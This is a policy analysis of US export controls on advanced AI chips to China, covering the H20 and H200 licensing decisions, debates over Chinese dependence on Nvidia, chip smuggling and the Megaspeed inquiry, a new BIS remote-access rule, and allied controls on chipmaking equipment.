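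The United States banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, then allowed them again in August on condition that the government received 15 percent of the revenue. The payment did not change what a Chinese buyer could do with the chip, so any security risk it posed in April remained in August.

In December 2025, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, the White House went further and endorsed sales of the H200. Commerce would now consider applications case by case. The H200's TPP, the rules' measure of processing power, is about 15,800, the same as the H100's and more than six times the H20's. It also has better memory.

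Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that the United States licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is more than double the roughly 400,000 Ascend chips that Huawei was expected to make in 2025. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

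But the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", and few chips moved at first. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the "very small quantity" included shipments to Hong Kong.

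By then Beijing was a bigger obstacle than Washington. It had blocked imports, and in August it began to let in some H200s under its own case-by-case licences. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company is thought to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Hong Kong, where the chips were supposed to go, lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). Meanwhile, Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market.

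Sales then rose sharply and stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the third quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included no licensed sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The United States still permitted the sales as December began.

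### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of the August 2025 decision said sales would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Their argument begins with CUDA, the software platform Nvidia has refined for almost two decades. Engineers who build on CUDA have to rework their code and learn new methods if they switch. While they stay, their companies buy from Nvidia instead of Huawei. Nvidia can spend the money on research, and Huawei loses both revenue and customers who would help it find and fix faults. Even if China doesn't stay dependent forever, a few years of lost orders for Huawei might help the United States more than the extra compute helps China.

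Janet Egan (not Brian Egan, who wrote about the Anthropic letter) replied in Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* in September 2025. She accepts that CUDA creates some lock-in, but compares a chip to a generator. A power company can cut off a customer or raise the price, but a generator's manufacturer loses that control once it sells the machine, and the owner can replace it or combine it with others. Similarly, a Chinese company can run its own software on Nvidia's chips today and add Chinese chips as they improve.

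Egan then offers evidence that companies can leave Nvidia. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia's chips but moved most of its work to Amazon's and Google's chips. Google DeepMind also depended on Nvidia for early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips. Both switched without a government telling them to, but Chinese companies are under pressure from Beijing, which has discouraged the use of some American chips through energy-efficiency rules and warned publicly about their security. Chinese companies have also learned from US controls that their supply could disappear. DeepSeek was already adapting its models to run on Chinese chips, and Huawei was working on ways to make CUDA run on chips from other manufacturers.

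Egan thinks Beijing will keep funding its chip industry whether or not Nvidia can sell to China, so sales would only speed up Chinese AI while that industry grows. Egan would rather American companies sell China access to cloud computing or to American models and applications, because they can withdraw a service.

The American examples are weaker evidence than Egan suggests. Anthropic and DeepMind could leave Nvidia because Amazon and Google had good alternatives in large quantities. A Chinese company may be able to rewrite its software for Huawei chips but not get enough of them. Egan's conclusion still holds, because a shortage makes American chips most valuable to China now, before it can replace them.

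In 2026 Beijing turned away chips that Chinese companies wanted, which supports Egan's claim that China would resist dependence. But this also gives some support to the case for selling, since Beijing would have less reason to limit imports if it thought Nvidia's sales did Huawei no harm. Nobody has measured that harm against the benefit the chips bring to Chinese AI developers, and the whole disagreement depends on that comparison.

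In *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration*, published by Just Security a week after the H200 decision, Michael Schiffer takes a position between the two sides. Schiffer wants China to keep relying on American products and thinks lost sales hurt the United States because revenue from China pays for research. He thinks repeated reversals are worse, because a customer who has watched Washington ban the H20 and then allow it has good reason to try Huawei.

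Schiffer would therefore put the tightest controls on chipmaking equipment. Only a few firms in allied countries make the most advanced machines, which are far harder to smuggle than chips, and China needs them to become self-sufficient. "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," as an analysis that Schiffer quotes puts it. Four other proposals accompany this one:

- Treat export controls as a supplement to investment in American chip manufacturing, and help US firms sell more in Europe and Asia.
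- Coordinate controls with allies, if possible through treaties.
- Keep the most important technologies out of trade bargaining.
- Protect the universities, capital markets and skilled workforce that produce new technology.

Schiffer opposed bans on chips like the H20 that companies had designed to comply with the rules, but also criticised the H200 decision as a sign that security controls were for sale. A government could hold both views by drawing a line between the two chips, but Schiffer doesn't say where. The proposal also has a timing problem, because equipment controls limit how many chips China can make in later years, whereas an H200 adds to China's compute as soon as it is installed.

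### Doubts about control as a strategy

Schiffer's article also contains the most direct challenge to the chip controls, which is that they hurt American companies without meaningfully slowing China. The main evidence given is DeepSeek's R1, along with smuggling and rented computing power. Pilz and Heim had already explained why one good model is weak evidence of how much more China could do with enough chips. The claim about American losses is easier to support, because the controls plainly cost Nvidia and AMD sales.

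Matthew Mittelsteadt and McBride had made a similar complaint in Just Security's *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race* in September 2024. They argued that after the 2022 rule, China invested more in its own chips, smugglers brought in restricted ones and Nvidia redesigned its products. These are reasons to doubt that the controls work well, but they don't show that compute is unimportant. The smuggling suggests that compute does matter, since buyers would not take the risk for chips they did not need.

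They mainly criticized proposed controls on AI software. Software crosses borders invisibly, and officials may struggle to tell a controlled model from other programs. They wanted Washington to rely on its existing powers over dangerous uses, such as nuclear and biological weapons, and to compete by setting technical standards and adapting American AI to other languages. McBride defended chip controls more clearly on the podcast five months later, saying that compute was a barrier for DeepSeek and that the United States also needed to do much more to promote its own technology.

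Claudia Wilson and Emmie Hine make a narrower argument, against export controls on open models, in Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* (February 2025). They were responding partly to a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would have banned the export of all AI models to China, including open ones. They argue that such a ban would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and that a determined buyer could still steal a copy or use an intermediary. They propose that developers instead assess each model's risks under independent oversight and release the most dangerous models only to vetted researchers.

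Wilson and Hine mention chip smuggling as a warning about export controls in general, but chips are harder to spread than open models. Anyone can copy a published model almost for free, while someone has to make and transport each smuggled chip. A government can therefore accept their whole argument and still restrict chips.

In August 2026, Schiffer raised a broader doubt about export controls in Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Schiffer says that controls "may buy time" and still impose real costs, especially on chipmaking, but can no longer decide which country leads in AI. The evidence includes the download figures from Hugging Face and the more than 200,000 models that developers have built from Alibaba's Qwen family. Schiffer thinks leadership will go to the country whose technology others adopt and where the best engineers want to work.

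A country could have the most compute and the best model while most of the world builds on another country's models, so success also depends on adoption. Schiffer acknowledges that downloads do not necessarily lead to products or revenue, which makes the download figures better evidence of reach than of power. They weaken the hope that chip controls alone can secure American leadership, but they don't justify selling China the H200.

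The newest of these articles, *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, October 2026), concerns the speed of American AI development. It argues that people who expect China to "win the AI race" if the United States slows its own work misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the false Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in missiles. A weaker China would make it less urgent for the United States to race, but would not by itself make chip sales safe. Parrack treats the compute advantage as what allows the United States to move more slowly, and lists the failure of export controls among the ways it could lose that advantage.

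## Smuggling, remote access and gaps between allies

The US government can refuse every export licence for China and still fail to limit China's compute. Smugglers bring in restricted chips, Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, and firms in allied countries can sell China the machines it needs to make its own chips.

### Smuggling and enforcement

Smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks lawful. A company in a country that is allowed to receive the chips orders servers, misleads the seller about who will use them and sends them on to China. In November 2025, for example, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with moving Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand using false paperwork. The indictment alleges that the defendants bought 400 A100s through a sham property company and that the chips reached China.

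The Justice Department announced a larger case the following month. It had broken up a ring that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Wire China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Many were H200s. On the day the department announced the case, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

The judge in a Houston smuggling case had ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House communications about the decision to allow sales. In June 2026 the judge withdrew the order and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The new policy covers only licensed sales to vetted customers, so it does not excuse someone who exported the same chip secretly. But prosecutors will find it harder to argue to a jury that the chip was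 too dangerous for China to have.

Court cases reveal only part of the smuggling. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Its researchers relied mainly on public reports because nobody counts successful smuggling. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would total about 2.2 billion TPP, almost three times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-group country over three years.

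The width of that range affects the policy argument, and citing only the middle figure makes the problem sound better measured than it is. At the low end, smuggling might supply one large training cluster. At the high end, the number of smuggled chips would rival China's reported output of Huawei Ascend chips that year, and most of the smuggled chips would be better.

BIS has few resources for policing this trade. Its 2025 budget of about $191 million had to cover both licensing and enforcement for every kind of controlled product, and the agency has lost many staff since then. David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee in February 2026 that the government was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

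### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Chips that can verify their location would partly make up for the shortage of inspectors. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be equipped to verify their location before they could be exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with.

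One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. However, a slow reply proves little, because an ordinary network fault can also cause one. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, since a thief who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

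Nvidia has argued against building "backdoors" or "kill switches" into chips, saying that hackers could exploit them and customers would stop trusting American products. The commercial concern is real, since Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. But checking a chip's location does not require a kill switch, and Nvidia later developed optional software that estimates location from communication delays.

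The bill would not address chips sold before it took effect, or chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre while a Chinese company uses them over the internet.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

In late 2026, Megaspeed brought smuggling to the centre of US politics. US investigators suspect the company, a Singapore data-centre operator and Nvidia customer, of routing Nvidia chips to China. On December 2, Just Security published *Nvidia Chips to China*, a timeline by Jesse Lee, a communications and political consultant in New York. Lee (2026) sets out to collect the relevant warnings, actions and inactions of the Trump administration, and the full title refers to what officials "knew, and when they knew it". Dates alone can rarely settle what officials knew, because they can show that a warning came before a decision but not that the person who made the decision had read it.

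Much of what the public knows about the Megaspeed case comes from unnamed officials. A separate compilation, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), marks which claims are allegations. *Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (Barber, 2026) adds the dates of a site visit and of Megaspeed's listing.

| Date | Event | Basis |
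|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Joint statement by Commerce and Justice |
| June 2025 | Federal investigators visit Megaspeed in Singapore | Barber |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel contacts the investigators, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS | Unnamed Commerce official |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed sources |
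| November 17, 2026 | The two departments say that Justice is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| November 23, 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed on its export restrictions list | Barber |

In August 2025, according to the unnamed official, Commerce staff declined to meet Nvidia's lawyer and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Kessler may have been protecting an inquiry, or he may have been responding to the fact that the emails had been passed on. Commerce says it followed the rules throughout. Singapore's government asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance".

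The 17 months between the site visit and the listing are harder to explain. A criminal investigation can justify a delay, because a public listing would warn the suspect. But there are also reports of resistance inside Commerce. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said Trump had approved curbs three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held them up. Trump said a few days later that Lutnick "might have delayed it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had reportedly pushed to blacklist Megaspeed, said "Commerce has the pen".

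The New York Times reported that, before Trump's trip to China in May 2026, a classified memo warned senior officials about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom the memo described as a Chinese spy. The memo remains secret, and Huang disputes that the woman is a Chinese asset. Unnamed officials said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed Trump on the matter during the trip, but Trump denied having heard about it then.

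In testimony before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports, and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and investors in an opening statement reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

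No charges or court filings in the Megaspeed case are public, according to Public Trust Tracker, and the Justice Department does not comment on ongoing investigations. Courts have therefore not tested the suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips or Huang's claim that Nvidia complied with the rules.

Two days before the Senate hearing, House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. Very little can be concluded from those totals without the questions. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the Senate committee also wants to hear from Lutnick and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

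### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting access to them. Export controls traditionally apply when someone ships an item, transfers it or releases controlled technology. A customer who sends data to a server in Malaysia and gets back a trained model has received none of the hardware. The October 2023 rule stopped companies with Chinese headquarters from buying restricted chips for their own foreign data centres without a licence, but they could still rent computing from data centres owned by others. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists such "third-party computing" among the parts of the chip supply chain that remained open to China.

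Nobody has published a reliable total for this trade. At the December hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. For a large developer, renting also has advantages over smuggling because it provides a working data centre with power, maintenance and technical support.

BIS released an interim final rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. In its announcement, BIS (2026) oddly described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is consistent with reports that other parts of the administration had lost patience with Commerce, but it does not prove them.

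The rule still controls hardware rather than the rental itself. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is:

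12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A cluster of that size is far too small to train a leading model quickly, so the rule also covers developers much smaller than the largest ones. BIS adds up the compute across "linked" data centres that share work as one system, so an operator cannot split a large contract between neighbouring buildings to stay under the threshold. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips. Operators that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

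This part of the rule applies worldwide, and the UAE's favoured status doesn't exempt data centres there. It therefore restores some of the protection Washington gave up when it let the UAE buy chips without individual licences.

BIS also imposed a separate licence requirement on chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The requirement excludes sales to qualifying companies with US headquarters or a US parent, but exporters must report those sales. American cloud companies can therefore expand in those countries more easily than local rivals. BIS may find American companies easier to supervise, but the exclusion gives the five governments a commercial reason to resent the requirement. In the same document, BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, 18 months after promising to.

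The rule depends on what the supplier knows, but a tenant can hide its ownership behind an intermediary as easily as a buyer can. The threshold applies to a data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company might stay below it by renting from several unconnected operators. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

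### Allied controls on chipmaking equipment

Export controls on chips delay China less if it can make its own, and the United States cannot prevent that alone. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on specialised machines. American firms lead in several types of these machines, but the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and Japanese firms make other essential equipment. Schiffer's proposal in Just Security to put the tightest controls on equipment therefore depends on cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments.

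*Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026), which Just Security published in July, argues that the United States must rally its partners to keep China from obtaining equipment critical to Chinese military ambitions. Chen and Tozzi are policy analysts at DSET, a think tank in Taipei.

The 2022 controls show why partners matter. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, China on its own would probably have needed decades to replace the withdrawn American machines, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Before the controls, Dutch and Japanese firms had little reason to spend billions of dollars competing with American firms in markets the Americans dominated. Once Washington barred the American firms from part of the Chinese market, that investment could start to look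 worthwhile. The Netherlands and Japan reduced the risk that their firms would fill the gap by introducing their own controls in 2023.

Maintenance of equipment in China is another gap in the controls. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) says that China's new immersion lithography machines are not ready for production, but that American and allied firms servicing equipment in China are speeding up progress on these machines. Even with a ban on new sales, the machines already in Chinese factories can keep running as long as someone supplies parts and engineers. Chiu thinks existing US rules allow a response.

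Washington can put a rule into force on the day it publishes it, but agreement among allies takes time. According to a CEPA analysis, the EU can act only after its 27 members reach a consensus, and updating its control list takes about a year. Members regard export controls as a matter of national security and often bypass the European Commission.

This difference in speed gives the United States a motive to extend its law to allied firms instead. BIS could use the foreign direct product rule to require a US licence to export Dutch and Japanese machines that depend on American technology to China. When BIS widened that rule for equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. Supporters of a tougher approach want to end such exemptions unless the allies match American restrictions. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) called advanced semiconductors China's largest strategic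 dependency on the United States and its allies, and noted that China spent $385 billion on semiconductor imports in 2024, more than it spent on oil.

Extending US law would also address part of the American industry's complaint, since foreign rivals could no longer make the sales that US firms had to refuse. But it would give those rivals a reason to remove American parts from their machines, and it would antagonise governments whose customs officers and inspectors must enforce the controls.

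American toolmakers fear Chinese competitors too. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad, unilateral US controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace American equipment, because Chinese factories no longer trust American suppliers. Once a factory has tested and approved a local machine and trained its staff to use it, American firms may struggle to win back its business.

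A different CSIS study, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, disputes how much the controls are to blame. It compares chipmaking equipment with electric cars, where Chinese firms advanced rapidly without facing similar controls. Tesla's Shanghai factory came to buy more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and over 60 of its suppliers joined Tesla's global supply chain. According to the study, Chinese toolmakers lag mainly because their products are much harder to make than electric cars, and unrestricted sales could have taught them more. The comparison weakens the claim that selling freely would have kept China dependent, though the two industries differ too much for it to measure the effect of the controls.

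The industry's fear is better founded for older equipment, which Chinese firms can already copy, than for the most advanced machines, for which they have no close substitute. That favours a short list of machines, parts and services that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict. Each country would lose fewer sales with a short list, and it would be easier to agree on. Washington could apply the foreign direct product rule only if a government refused, and keep exempting countries that adopted equivalent controls.
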